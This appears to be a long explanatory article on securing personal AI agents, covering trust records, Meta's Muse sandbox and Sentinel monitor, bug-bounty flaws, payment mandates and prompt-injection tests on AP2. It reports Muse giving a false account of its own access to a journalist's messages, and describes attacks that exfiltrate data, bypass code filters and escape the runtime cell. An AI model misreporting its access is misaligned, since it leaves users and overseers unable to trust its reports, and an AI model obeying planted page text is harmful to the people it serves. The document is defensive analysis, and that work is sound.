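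The calculation also depends on someone noticing every failure. ChatGPT showed no sign on screen when ShadowLeak sent out an employee's address, so a user would have counted that task as a success.

Ken Schachter, a game developer who built a trust system for his own agents, describes a milder version of this problem in *Earned Autonomy*. His system at first counted every approval as a success, so agents earned the right to act alone on work that people were rewriting before they approved it. He now gives an agent less credit the more a person changes its draft, and calls this the system's most useful feature.

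### An attacker can wait

The 1.5% figure is based on the assumption that failures occur at random and at a constant rate, but attackers don't choose targets at random. If an agent gains access as its record grows, the best time to attack is after its owner has given it access to the bank account.

An attacker could help build the record. A dishonest supplier might send small, genuine invoices for six months and then a large false one. The agent would have a spotless history with that supplier, and its owner would have stopped checking.

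Sato's security section covers agents that game their own scores and operators who tamper with the decay settings, but not an outsider who waits for an agent to gain wider access before attacking. Like the mail assistant's three months of sensible drafts, his scores don't show how an agent would respond to such an attack. Planting harmless test attacks among an agent's ordinary tasks would help to show this, but only for the kinds of attack that the tests include.

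### Small purchases and large transfers

An agent that has bought printer paper two hundred times has shown that it can do that task, but its record is much weaker evidence of whether it would notice a changed account number on a house deposit.

The usual reply is to keep a separate record for each kind of task. Sato recommends this for agents that work in several areas. Schachter considers it essential because his early version kept one record per agent, which let agents that were good at routine work take new and risky actions alone. His current system starts every new task category from the uniform prior used in the calculation above.

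Separate records take longer to build. If the 200 successes are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each kind has only 20, and its bound rises from 1.5% back to 13%. The records that matter most would also be the shortest, since few people make more than a handful of $20,000 transfers in a year.

The categories also have to separate small amounts from large ones. Schachter's system decides whether to ask the user by multiplying the stakes of an action by the agent's estimated chance of failure and by the uncertainty of that estimate. The stakes can range only from 0.1 to 1, so the most serious action counts at most ten times as much as the most trivial, even though a $20,000 transfer is a thousand times larger than a $20 purchase.

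If both belonged to one category with 200 clean purchases, the transfer would score about 0.00005. Schachter's example of an action that needs no approval, sending a support ticket to the finance team, scores 0.0004. His formula would therefore let the agent transfer the $20,000 without asking. He could fix this flaw in his scale by letting the stakes grow with the amount.

### After a model update

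An agent's maker can replace the underlying model while the agent keeps its name, tokens and record. Some of the 200 successes then came from a model that is no longer running.

Sato ties the record to the agent's technical identity and restarts it if that identity changes, but he sets no reset for a new model under the same identity. After a provider updated its model, one of Schachter's agents began writing noticeably worse emails to publishers, and within two weeks its score fell far enough that it had to go back to submitting drafts. Two weeks is a long time for an agent to be sending bad emails, even if it is a reasonable time for a score to react. Schachter's system now also becomes less certain about an agent whenever its model changes.

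A full reset after each update would be safer, but the record might never get long enough to be useful. An agent that pays one bill a day and gets a new model every two months would never have more than about 60 successes, which leaves an upper bound of nearly 5% on its failure rate. Keeping part of the old record is a sensible compromise, but how much to keep is a guess unless someone has tested both models on the same tasks.

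### Capping the loss

A cap on losses avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the failure rate. If software outside the model limits an agent to $50 per payment and $200 per month, the owner can lose at most $200 in a month through those payments. The limit holds whether the agent fails 1.5% of the time or every time, even against an attacker who has waited a year.

A good record is more useful for decisions below such a cap. It can justify dropping the approval prompt for a $20 purchase, where a mistake costs little and the agent makes enough purchases to give a meaningful error rate, but it is a poor reason to raise the cap to $20,000.

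Email has no equivalent of a $200 spending limit. One forwarded password reset could cost the owner more money than a year of bad purchases would, and the owner can't know the amount beforehand. The closest substitute is to restrict which messages the agent can read and where it can send them, and to keep those restrictions however good its record becomes.

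## Meta's Muse: access by stages and passwords the model cannot see

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. The agent runs on a computer in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta doesn't describe any scores like Sato's, so the user widens Muse's access herself, one setting at a time. If she trusts it too soon, the software around the agent is supposed to limit the damage.

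### From reading mail to sending it

Suppose a tenant wants help with emails from her landlord. She connects her mailbox and lets Muse read emails but not send them, an arrangement Meta gives as an example in its November 2026 guide for UK users. Muse can then go through new mail on its own and tell her that the landlord has proposed a date for repairs, but she still writes the reply.

After a few weeks she lets Muse send mail too, but it shows her each message and waits for her approval. If that becomes tedious, she can let it take some steps without asking and choose how long the permission lasts. A permission can also cover a single task, service or transaction, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

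Axios reports that Meta's executives wanted to avoid approval fatigue, so Muse goes ahead with lower-risk actions the user has already authorised and asks about more sensitive ones. Purchases need the user's approval every time, regardless of Muse's track record. Meta promises that "each yes covers only what you approved", but doesn't explain in the guide how Muse decides whether approval of one reply to a landlord extends to the next.

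Meta also doesn't say, there or in its launch announcement, what enforces the read-only setting. If an attacker took over the agent, a read-only Gmail token would still stop it from sending email, but a limit in Muse's own software might not.

Muse may also start with more access than a new user chose to give it. It connects to Facebook, Instagram and Threads automatically if she keeps those accounts in the same Accounts Centre, Meta's shared settings page. It can then see whatever she can see on them.

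### A computer with two compartments

Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and that letting it run unattended with their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". He says his colleagues designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack.

Each user gets a virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software. Many VMs can share the same hardware, but each should be sealed off from the others. Sheasha describes two isolated areas within the VM. The first, called the runtime cell, holds the agent's software, the user's files and every tool that Muse runs. The second holds the security services and the more sensitive data. Administrator rights inside the cell don't apply outside it, so even if a malicious web page took over the whole cell,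 it shouldn't be able to switch off the security services.

One of those services uses separate models to inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model, partly to detect prompt injection. The main model runs outside the VM, so the VM has to send it some of the user's data.

Another service, Sentinel, checks outgoing traffic. According to Meta's launch announcement, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Sentinel asks the user for permission when necessary. A request like the one that leaked an employee's address in ShadowLeak would have to pass this check.

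Muse can't override Sentinel, but Sentinel still has to recognise which requests are harmful. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests a model makes at least some of its decisions, and an attacker can try to fool a model.

### One login, from the password to the open account

The third service is a credential store. According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, it holds the user's passwords and OAuth tokens where the model can't read them, and the model uses surrogate strings in their place. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, describes it similarly.

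Suppose the tenant's landlord takes repair requests through an online portal. Together, these accounts suggest a login like this:

1. The tenant types her portal password into Muse's browser, and it goes into the credential store, outside the runtime cell.
2. Muse gets a surrogate, which is useless to anyone who steals it.
3. When Muse needs to report a broken boiler, it fills in the surrogate and submits the login form.
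4. Sentinel checks the outgoing request and asks the tenant if it needs her permission.
5. At the edge of the VM, the credential service replaces the surrogate with the real password.
6. The portal accepts the password and opens a session, as it would if she had signed in herself.

The model never has the password, so no stranger's email can persuade it to reveal it.

Other companies use the same design. Cloudflare, which runs websites and software for other businesses, added it to its agent sandboxes in April 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the simplest alternative is to put an ordinary token inside the sandbox, but then the operator has to trust that nothing inside it will leak the token.

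The service that inserts a secret also has to check where the secret is going. Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating programming agents, kept users' keys outside the sandbox but didn't enforce the approved destinations strictly enough. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that a change to a third-party add-on could make the product send keys to destinations the user had never approved. This could happen without the agent seeing a key or escaping from its sandbox. Docker released a fix on November 30, 2026.

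At launch, Meta announced that support for 1Password, a password manager, was "coming soon". It would let Muse use logins the user has already saved. This would be convenient, but a password manager can hold hundreds of logins, and the task of dealing with the tenant's boiler requires only one. It would be safer for the manager to release one login at a time with the user's approval, as OpenAI's dots now do with saved logins.

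### Filtering codes and reset links

Hiding a password achieves little if the agent can reset it through the inbox. Meta tells users that Muse ignores password-reset links and one-time codes in connected email.

Muse's filter would let the tenant's agent read emails from her landlord but not a password reset link from her bank, which is roughly what most people would want. Gmail's scopes offer nothing like this.

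A filter can only remove codes it recognises. One researcher got codes past Muse's filter and earned $90,000 from Meta for reporting it. Such misses probably aren't random, because a filter that doesn't recognise one bank's layout is likely to miss every code from that bank.

Filtering also means that Muse presumably can't finish a login that requires an emailed code until the user enters it. Meta's description covers only email, but many codes arrive by text message. If Muse can also read a person's texts or phone notifications, those would need a similar filter.

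### What researchers found

Meta pays outside researchers to report flaws in Muse. On November 2 it disclosed that it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, out of more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. The article describes five of them.

| Award | Boundary that failed | What an attacker could reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
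| $300,000 | The check on who could connect to a test VM | Conversations and tokens on VMs used by Meta's staff |
| $90,000 | The separation between a web page and messages from Muse's own browsing tool | Actions that Muse's safeguards should have blocked |
| $90,000 | The filter for one-time codes | Codes in connected email |
| $50,000 | The barrier between Muse's Android app and other apps on the phone | Possibly credentials from the Muse app |
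| $1,000 | The Mac app's protection against someone with access to the computer | Anything the Mac app had permission to do |

Meta says it has fixed all five. They account for $531,000, which leaves about $670,000 for the other 59 findings, and some of those were presumably serious too.

The most expensive flaw was in a Meta service that, like OpenClaw's gateway, trusted requests that appeared to come from inside. The researcher found it about four months before launch, and Meta shut the service down. eWEEK notes that Meta hasn't disclosed how many test machines the flaw exposed, what the tokens allowed or whether the company revoked them. Fixing a flaw doesn't by itself disable a token that someone has already copied.

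Meta reports that its classifiers now detect the original malicious web page attack and 100 variations of it. That is encouraging, but Meta tested its own fix and didn't publish how often the classifiers block harmless pages. An attacker would also look for a variation outside those 100.

Another flaw, made public in September, could have given an attacker access to a user's VM and the emails and files stored there, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. The user would first have had to ask Muse to process a link to a malicious page and then choose "allow" on a prompt with a security notice, as Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* explains. Meta lowered the flaw's severity rating and made the warnings more prominent.

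That response depends on people reading the warning. The Straits Times cites an estimate that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, and some users will choose "allow" whatever the notice says.

The security company NebuSec got further with a series of flaws it disclosed in November. A malicious web page let its researchers run their own code in the runtime cell, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. A weakness in Sentinel then let them send out the user's conversations and stored memories. They could also change the information about the user in those memories.

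The researchers then broke out of the cell and took control of the whole VM. This gave them the login credentials that Muse couldn't see, and Sentinel could no longer restrict what they sent. They didn't reach anyone else's VM. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published its work, and TechRadar found no reports of attacks on real users.

NebuSec's result shows that a credential store on the same VM as the agent, though it hides passwords from the model, doesn't hide them from an attacker who controls the operating system. A store on a separate machine would have given the attacker another barrier to get past, but someone in full control of the VM might still have been able to use the logins.

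The next barrier is the VM itself, and Meta's engineers found flaws in it shortly before launch. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports, based on internal posts and an anonymous source at the company, that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user access sensitive internal Meta databases. The problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

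Security teams worked nights and weekends to fix the flaws. They also reduced what Muse's agents could access and restricted the network addresses that the host machines could contact. According to an internal post, this work began on August 27, less than two weeks before launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the public had started using Muse.

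The source told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers consider a massive data breach inevitable. This is one person's account of colleagues' opinions. The internal posts are evidence that the work was urgent, but not that the protections were poor.

### What a hidden password protects

Suppose Muse is signed in to the tenant's repair portal when a malicious page deceives it. Muse can't reveal her password, but it can still cancel the boiler repair or tell the landlord that she is moving out. The portal will accept either request because it comes from a valid session, and Sentinel may not stop it because the tenant has approved traffic to that site.

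An agent can misuse a session even when there is no attacker. YouTuber Matt Robb said that Muse mishandled a sale on Facebook Marketplace, exposing his address, and that a buyer turned up while he was away. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that Meta was examining the case. If Robb is right, better password storage wouldn't have helped him, because Muse was supposed to be using his Facebook account.

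Isolation also can't protect data that the product makes public. eWEEK reports that Meta paused Muse's sharing feature after people's sensitive conversations became publicly discoverable.

Hiding the password is still worthwhile because it limits what an attacker can do and for how long. A stolen password works from any computer until the tenant changes it, and it may open other accounts if she has reused it. An attacker who only deceives Muse must work through Muse, stay within its permissions and get past Sentinel's checks, and loses access when the tenant disconnects the account.

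But one session may be enough to do harm, because the tenant can't recall an email to her landlord by disconnecting Muse the next day. A read-only setting or an approval prompt could have stopped the email.

### The dispute over a journalist's messages

All these protections apply to the computer in Meta's cloud. Muse also has apps for phones and Macs, and what they can read depends largely on the permissions the device gives them.

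In September 2026, Inc. columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read his private messages without permission. He had installed it on an iPhone and a Mac mini he keeps for testing agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, he had been texting a podcast co-host about his decision not to buy the new iPhone. Muse then suggested the subject would make a good article.

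Aten asked Muse how it knew. Muse replied that its Mac app could read incoming notifications, but that it had no access to his chat history. When he investigated, he found that Muse was syncing the Mac's Messages database and had reached row 187,462, which suggests it had access to years of messages, or at least to much more than a few recent notifications.

Aten maintained he hadn't given Muse Full Disk Access, the Mac permission that lets an app read nearly everything on the computer. Meta's head of communications, Andy Stone, replied that Muse can't read messages unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access and an optional Messages connector. According to NDTV Profit, David Singleton, a Meta executive, added that even a bug in the app couldn't bypass these protections. Singleton also said Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

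An independent test supports Meta on the technical point. In *Muse privacy and trust*, the Mac developer Reece (2026) describes adding code to his own app to read the Messages database, which macOS blocked because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the database through another app that did have Full Disk Access, macOS showed a prompt, which he thinks Aten would have noticed.

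Full Disk Access was therefore most likely on at some point without Aten realising or remembering it. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a developer, Jeff Johnson, who is sure of this and blames Aten. But Reece's test shows how macOS behaved on his own computer, and he acknowledges that reconstructing what happened on Aten's is very hard. Nobody has established when Muse gained access to the database, or which setting allowed it.

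Tsai, who also develops Mac software, says such disputes are hard to settle because users can't see what an app has done with Full Disk Access. An app also can't request a narrower version, so one that needs only a user's mail gets access to their messages and browsing history too. In early October, Apple announced that it would require more explicit action from users before an app could have this permission, and mentioned AI agents as a reason. That should make accidental grants rarer, but wouldn't by itself narrow the permission.

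Muse's false explanation is a problem even if Meta is right about everything else. In its UK guide, Meta advises people to ask Muse what it can access. Aten did nearly that, and by Meta's account the answer was wrong. The device's settings and the list of connected apps are better evidence because they don't depend on the model describing itself correctly.

In later tests that Reuters published on November 18, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages on Android through its access to notifications, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026). The user hadn't connected Signal to Muse. Signal's encryption still worked, but the phone had already decrypted the messages to display them. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

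Meta called the examples isolated incidents and repeated that Muse uses only permissions people explicitly grant. That may be true, but people who allow notification access during setup may not realise that it includes their private chats. Reuters also described a different route on Macs, which Apple has since restricted. None of this shows what happened on Aten's computer, but his evidence pointed to the database.

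### The Confidential VM

SiliconANGLE points out that Muse asks for access to email, finances and health data, far more than Facebook or Instagram can access. According to AI Central, company policy at launch restricted which Meta employees could look inside a user's virtual machine, but no encryption prevented employees from doing so.

Meta promised to change this later in 2026 with Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so even Meta could not read it. Zuckerberg said the company had recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Signal, to design it. Meta also promised to publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but gave no dates for either.

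The September launch didn't include the Confidential VM. Meta's November guide for UK users covers passwords, permissions and privacy but doesn't mention the VM, which suggests it still wasn't available then. Meta hasn't said it has dropped the plan.

If Meta delivers this design, users will no longer have to take the company's word that employees can't read their data. It might also make it harder for an attacker who escapes one user's VM to read another user's data. Meta will have to explain how Muse can work overnight when only the sleeping user holds the key, and how it will protect the text sent from the VM to the model.

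It would do much less against NebuSec's attack, because Muse must read the user's data while it works, and an attacker who controls the running machine could read that data too. It would also do nothing to stop a deceived agent acting in an open session.

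## Payments: spending limits, signed mandates and one-time card numbers

Payment details can give an agent much less power than a login does, because a payment company can issue a card number that works for only one purchase. Even if a web page deceives the agent, the agent can't use that number to make a second purchase.

Payment companies are also developing mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The shop and the payment companies check each purchase against the mandate. Like a one-time card number, a mandate limits what the agent can spend, but it also shows what the user agreed to.

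### A card number that works once

Stripe, a payments company, runs a digital wallet called Link. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, an agent makes a purchase by sending Link a spend request for a specific amount at a specific seller. If the customer approves, Link gives the agent a single-use payment credential, so the agent never sees the customer's real card or bank number. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that the credential can also carry limits on amount, currency and merchant, so a thief who copied it would have little use for it.

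OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she sees the merchant, items, total, card and any available shipping or recurring-payment terms (Tyagi, *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*), then approves with her face, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a network token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and charges the purchase to the real card (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026).

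Online shops were already using such tokens when Mastercard and Visa announced versions for agents in spring 2025. Mastercard planned to let users set purchase limits and choose which categories to allow, according to BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You*. Each Visa token works only for a particular agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

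When a spending limit is part of the credential, rather than only shown on the approval screen, the payment system can refuse a larger charge. For example, it can refuse a $149 charge on a Link credential with a $99 limit. A ChatGPT Wallet user approves a particular total, but neither Help Net Security nor The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports whether the token itself is limited to that total.

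A valid token also doesn't guarantee a sale. The tokens work with existing checkouts, but a shop's fraud software may misclassify the agent as a criminal's bot and decline the order. Delta, United and Amazon ban agents from making purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

### What a mandate contains

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. Most shoppers won't encounter it yet. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis from August, used a custom testbed because no public AP2 deployment existed.

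Early versions of AP2 had three mandates, for the buyer's intent, the cart and the payment. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate authorises one finished order.

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it authorises | The order | The payment for that order |
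| Main fields when closed | The order signed by the merchant, and a hash of it | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the card or account |
| Optional fields when closed | Creation and expiry times | Creation and expiry times, payment date, risk data |
| Limits when open | Merchants, acceptable items and quantities | Payees, amount, card or account, payment date, repeat payments and total budget |
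| Who verifies it | The merchant | The credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Because both mandates contain the hash of the same order, nobody can take permission to pay for a coffee maker and attach it to an order for a television. The credential provider is the wallet or other service that supplies the payment details.

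If the buyer is present, she sees and approves the finished order on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in her wallet app. The surface then signs both closed mandates. AP2 requires it to run on ordinary code, without a language model, so that a deceived agent can't change what she sees.

If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she approves open mandates on the same kind of screen. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the verifiers check them against her limits.

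AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the company that makes the agent to sign a mandate with its own key after the user approves. The mandate then shows only that the company vouched for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence than the user's own signature if they later disagree about what the user approved.

### Buying a coffee maker

Suppose a buyer wants a coffee maker for at most $100, from a particular shop, with delivery by Friday. She also wants the agent's permission to expire that night. The three systems handle her limits differently.

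| Limit | Link | ChatGPT Wallet | AP2 with open mandates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most $100 | The spend request gives the exact amount | She sees the total before approving | An amount limit in the Payment Mandate |
| One shop | The spend request names the seller | She sees the merchant before approving | Limits on the merchant and the payee |
| Permission ends tonight | The credential works once | She approves one purchase, and the token has an expiry date | An expiry time in both mandates |
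| Delivery by Friday | She has to check | She sees shipping terms if they are available | Someone must add a delivery limit to the protocol |

With Link or ChatGPT Wallet, the agent finds a $99 model and she approves the purchase. With AP2, she can approve her limits and go to bed:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, and the trusted surface shows her the limits. She approves with a fingerprint.
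2. The agent chooses a coffee maker. The shop signs an order for it at $99.
3. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that order.
4. The credential provider checks the payment against her limits and issues a payment token.
5. The shop checks the order against her limits and against its own records, then starts the payment.
6. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order. The shop and the processor send signed receipts.

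None of AP2's built-in limits covers delivery. The closest is the payment date in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, which controls only when the money moves. A developer can define a delivery limit by giving it a name, a data format and a rule for checking it, but the shop's software would have to support it too.

A smaller problem is that AP2's documentation is inconsistent about the unit for the amount limit. It defines the amount in whole cents, so $100 is written as 10000, but one of its examples uses dollars with a decimal point. Software that followed the example would read 10000 as dollars and let the agent spend $10,000. A careful developer would notice the discrepancy, but two companies shouldn't have to rely on that to read the limit the same way.

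She also can't sign a mandate for "a decent coffee maker", because the item limit in AP2 is a list of product numbers. The agent has to propose particular models first. Suppose it lists two from the shop, a good one at $79 and a poor one at $99. She hasn't heard of either and approves both.

### A poor choice that passes every check

That night the agent opens the shop's page for the $99 model. The page falsely claims that the $79 model has been discontinued and that the $99 one is its improved replacement. The agent believes this and orders the poor $99 model.

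| Check | Who makes it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this an allowed shop? | Shop and credential provider | Yes |
| Is this item on her list? | Shop | Yes |
| Is the price at most $100? | Credential provider | Yes |
| Are the mandates still valid? | Shop and credential provider | Yes |
| Will it arrive by Friday, if the shop supports that limit? | Shop | Yes |
| Does the payment match the order? | Payment processor | Yes |
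| Is it the better coffee maker? | Nobody | No |

The mandate proves that she authorised the agent to buy this item at this price, but not that the agent chose well. The limits still helped, since she has lost at most $99 and the shop can't have charged her for an espresso machine.

A mandate listing only the $79 model could have prevented the purchase, because the shop's check would have rejected the other one. But she would have had to do the shopping herself to know which model to list, and that was the job she gave the agent.

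Approval at the time of purchase might not help much either. Her phone would show a coffee maker for $99 from the shop she named, which looks like what she asked for. To catch the mistake, she would need to see that the agent had passed over a $79 model and why.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* accepts that the model may choose badly, and the protocol relies on the limits to contain the damage. That is a reasonable aim for a payment protocol, but a shopper told that her purchase was "verified" may expect more.

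### What security tests found

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of AP2, built the version of the process in which the buyer is present and attacked it with prompt injection. It ran only ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes. It drew attention to the gap in the coffee-maker example, that signatures protect the purchase but not the reasoning that leads to it. *Beyond the Mandate*, a wider study of the protocol, similarly points out that product listings and messages between agents shape a mandate before anyone signs it.

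The most detailed test is in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), which ran AP2's sample software, version 0.2.0, unmodified. The buyer and the wallet were honest, but a malicious merchant could write anything in its product descriptions. All the wallet's users were fictional.

| What the merchant's text did | What failed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
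| Told the agent to look up someone else's payment methods | The wallet let the agent name any user | 90% |
| Told the agent to alter the order | Nothing compared the signed order with the original listing | 56% |
| Made a false claim about stock or a newer model | No check failed, because the order matched the listing | 73.3% |

The first attack reached card descriptions, such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers. It happened before any mandate existed, so no limit in a mandate could have stopped it.

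The problem in the coffee-maker example is the false claim. Developers train models to distrust instructions in a web page, but this text contains no instruction. The agent accepts the claim as fact and uses it to choose the more expensive product. This is similar to the planted data that got past CaMeL's normal rules.

These percentages don't estimate how often real shoppers would lose money. Louck and colleagues refined the wording of their attacks against an undefended agent and reported the final round. They used small, cheap Gemini models because AP2's sample agents use that line by default. The 73.3% also counts cases in which the agent recommended the more expensive product, which a buyer might still have refused.

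Stronger models didn't reliably solve the problem, though. The false claims had some success against all seventeen Google models in the study. A model from another company fell for them only 1.2% of the time, so training can apparently teach a model to resist them. But a shopper can't easily tell whether the model she is using will resist them.

The sample agent in these tests also put no limits in its mandates, and AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. Another AP2 sample agent, for purchases without the buyer present, does limit the payee and the amount, but Louck and colleagues didn't run the false-claim attack against it from start to finish. An amount limit would stop an upgrade to a $300 machine, but there is no reason to expect it to stop an upgrade to a $99 one.

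They propose a defence that compares the signed order with what the merchant originally displayed and stops the agent from naming another user's account. In their tests, it blocked the first two attacks without blocking honest purchases. It can't block the false claim, so it prompts the buyer to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two products that fit the request.

But it skips that question if the buyer has set a budget, on the assumption that she has already agreed to spend that much. The coffee-maker buyer set a limit of $100, so she would get no warning about the $99 model. A budget is what someone is willing to pay for a good coffee maker, and it seems wrong to treat it as consent to pay that much for a bad one. Asking every time would fix this, but it would mean more approval prompts.

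### Approving each purchase, or approving in advance

Stripe's Link and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet launched requiring users to approve every purchase. Stripe plans to let customers set spending limits and decide when an agent can act without asking. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by spending limit, category or period, with additional safeguards.

Requiring the user to approve each purchase limits losses because a deceived agent can't buy again without another approval. But approval fatigue can lead users to approve requests without checking them, and some purchases can't wait for approval. AP2's documentation gives the example of an agent told to buy two concert tickets near the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. If the agent has to wait until morning for approval, the tickets may be gone.

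If the user approves a ticket purchase in advance, the agent can buy the tickets immediately, but the user has to anticipate what could go wrong. "Near the stage" isn't one of AP2's built-in limits. A merchant that doubts it can meet the request may ask the user to confirm, which is safer but means the purchase is no longer unattended.

The possible loss grows when a permission covers repeated purchases. Suppose the coffee drinker lets her agent order beans once a month for a year, at up to $40 an order. If every order is bad and she never notices, she could lose up to $480. A total budget of $200 would limit the loss to that amount. If she approves each order, a bad one costs her at most $40 before she has a chance to stop.

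AP2 requires whoever enforces a budget to add up earlier payments under the same mandate. For a one-off purchase, it also forbids the agent to start a second order under a mandate unless the first was rejected. But a hijacked agent might ignore that rule, and the credential provider, card network or payment processor "MAY" reject overlapping orders but doesn't have to. If none of them does, a mandate for one $99 coffee maker could be used to buy several. A one-time card protects better against this because it doesn't rely on the agent to follow the rule.

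Expiry involves a similar compromise. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can do the job. That might be an hour for buying the coffee maker, but an agent waiting for a price to fall needs weeks, which also gives an attacker weeks to mislead it.

In *Auth for the agentic era*, a 2026 talk, Colin Sidoti says permission given in advance is not enough for sensitive actions. Sidoti, whose company Clerk sells sign-in tools to developers, wants services to know which task a person approved and to ask again when an agent attempts a sensitive action. He says no standard yet describes how to do this. Payments are further along, because a spend request already ties a credential to one purchase.

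For most people, a small budget seems to be enough of a safeguard when an agent buys beans, since they will notice any mistake when they taste them. An airline ticket should require its own approval.

### Who pays for a bad purchase

ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for "eligible disputes". The Paypers gives defective items as an example and describes no extra protection for an agent's bad judgment. Purchases also remain subject to the card issuer's decisions.

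This fits a warning from Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks. He told Kiplinger, a personal-finance publication, that banks hold customers responsible for a purchase if they authorised an AI to act. Who chose the coffee maker matters if the customer claims the agent picked the wrong one, but not if the customer claims it arrived broken.

Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, but it gives no conditions, so a cardholder would need to check which agents qualify, what counts as incorrect and how soon she must complain. The protection might apply when an agent orders six coffee makers instead of one, but not when it orders a poor one. It is also unclear whether it covers a purchase she approved herself in ChatGPT Wallet.

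Link customers can pay from a card or a bank account. Their rights may depend on which they choose, because bank transfers have their own liability rules. A one-time card number limits what a seller can charge, but doesn't by itself entitle the buyer to a refund.

Mandates and approval records could help settle disputes, though not always in the buyer's favour.

| What went wrong | What the signed record would show |
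| --- | --- |
| The shop charged $149 instead of $99 | The buyer authorised only $99 |
| The shop sent a different model | Which model the buyer ordered |
| The parcel never arrived | That she ordered it, but not whether the shop sent it |
| The coffee maker arrived broken | What she ordered, but not its condition |
| The agent chose a poor model | That the purchase was within her limits |

In the last case, the record is good evidence for the shop. The buyer's best argument is that the product page contained false claims, but the signed order need not include what the page said about other models. By the time she complains, the shop may have changed the page. She would have a stronger case if her agent had saved a copy of what it read before buying. AP2 leaves disputes to others, so even then the outcome would depend on the card issuer's rules.

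Kiplinger also suggests giving the agent a separate account with a small balance. This works even if the shop doesn't support AP2 or the card company rejects a claim. If the account holds $100 and can't be overdrawn, the owner can't lose more than $100 when the agent buys a bad coffee maker.

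## The banks' response to agents that log in as the customer

A small separate account limits the owner's losses only if the agent can't reach her other accounts. If she gives it her online banking password and her savings are at the same bank, it can refill the small account from her savings. In October 2026, several large US banks said they don't let outside agents sign in with a customer's password, and some rewrote their terms so that customers who share a password bear the risk.

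### Three blocks and one change of terms

JPMorgan Chase spoke first, on October 13, when its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank wouldn't let in "just any outside agent" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A spokeswoman confirmed the same day that the bank was already blocking outside agents (Cybernews, *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*). Three other companies announced measures within a week. The table draws on a legal summary by National Law Review (2026).

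| Company | Date | What it did | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPMorgan Chase | October 13 | Said it blocks outside agents that sign in with a customer's password | Reading some data, such as balances, through an open banking provider |
| Charles Schwab | October 16 | Said it blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Nothing new yet, but it is developing connections that can read information without moving money |
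| Citi | October 16 | Said outside agents may not log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms | Limited reading through certain open banking providers |
| Wells Fargo | Terms effective November 24 | Made customers responsible for what their agents do | Agents, at the customer's own risk |

An open banking provider is a company, such as Plaid, that passes account data from a bank to an app with the customer's permission.

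Wells Fargo didn't announce a block on agents, so they may still be able to sign in. However, the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) reserves the right to restrict or block certain tools.

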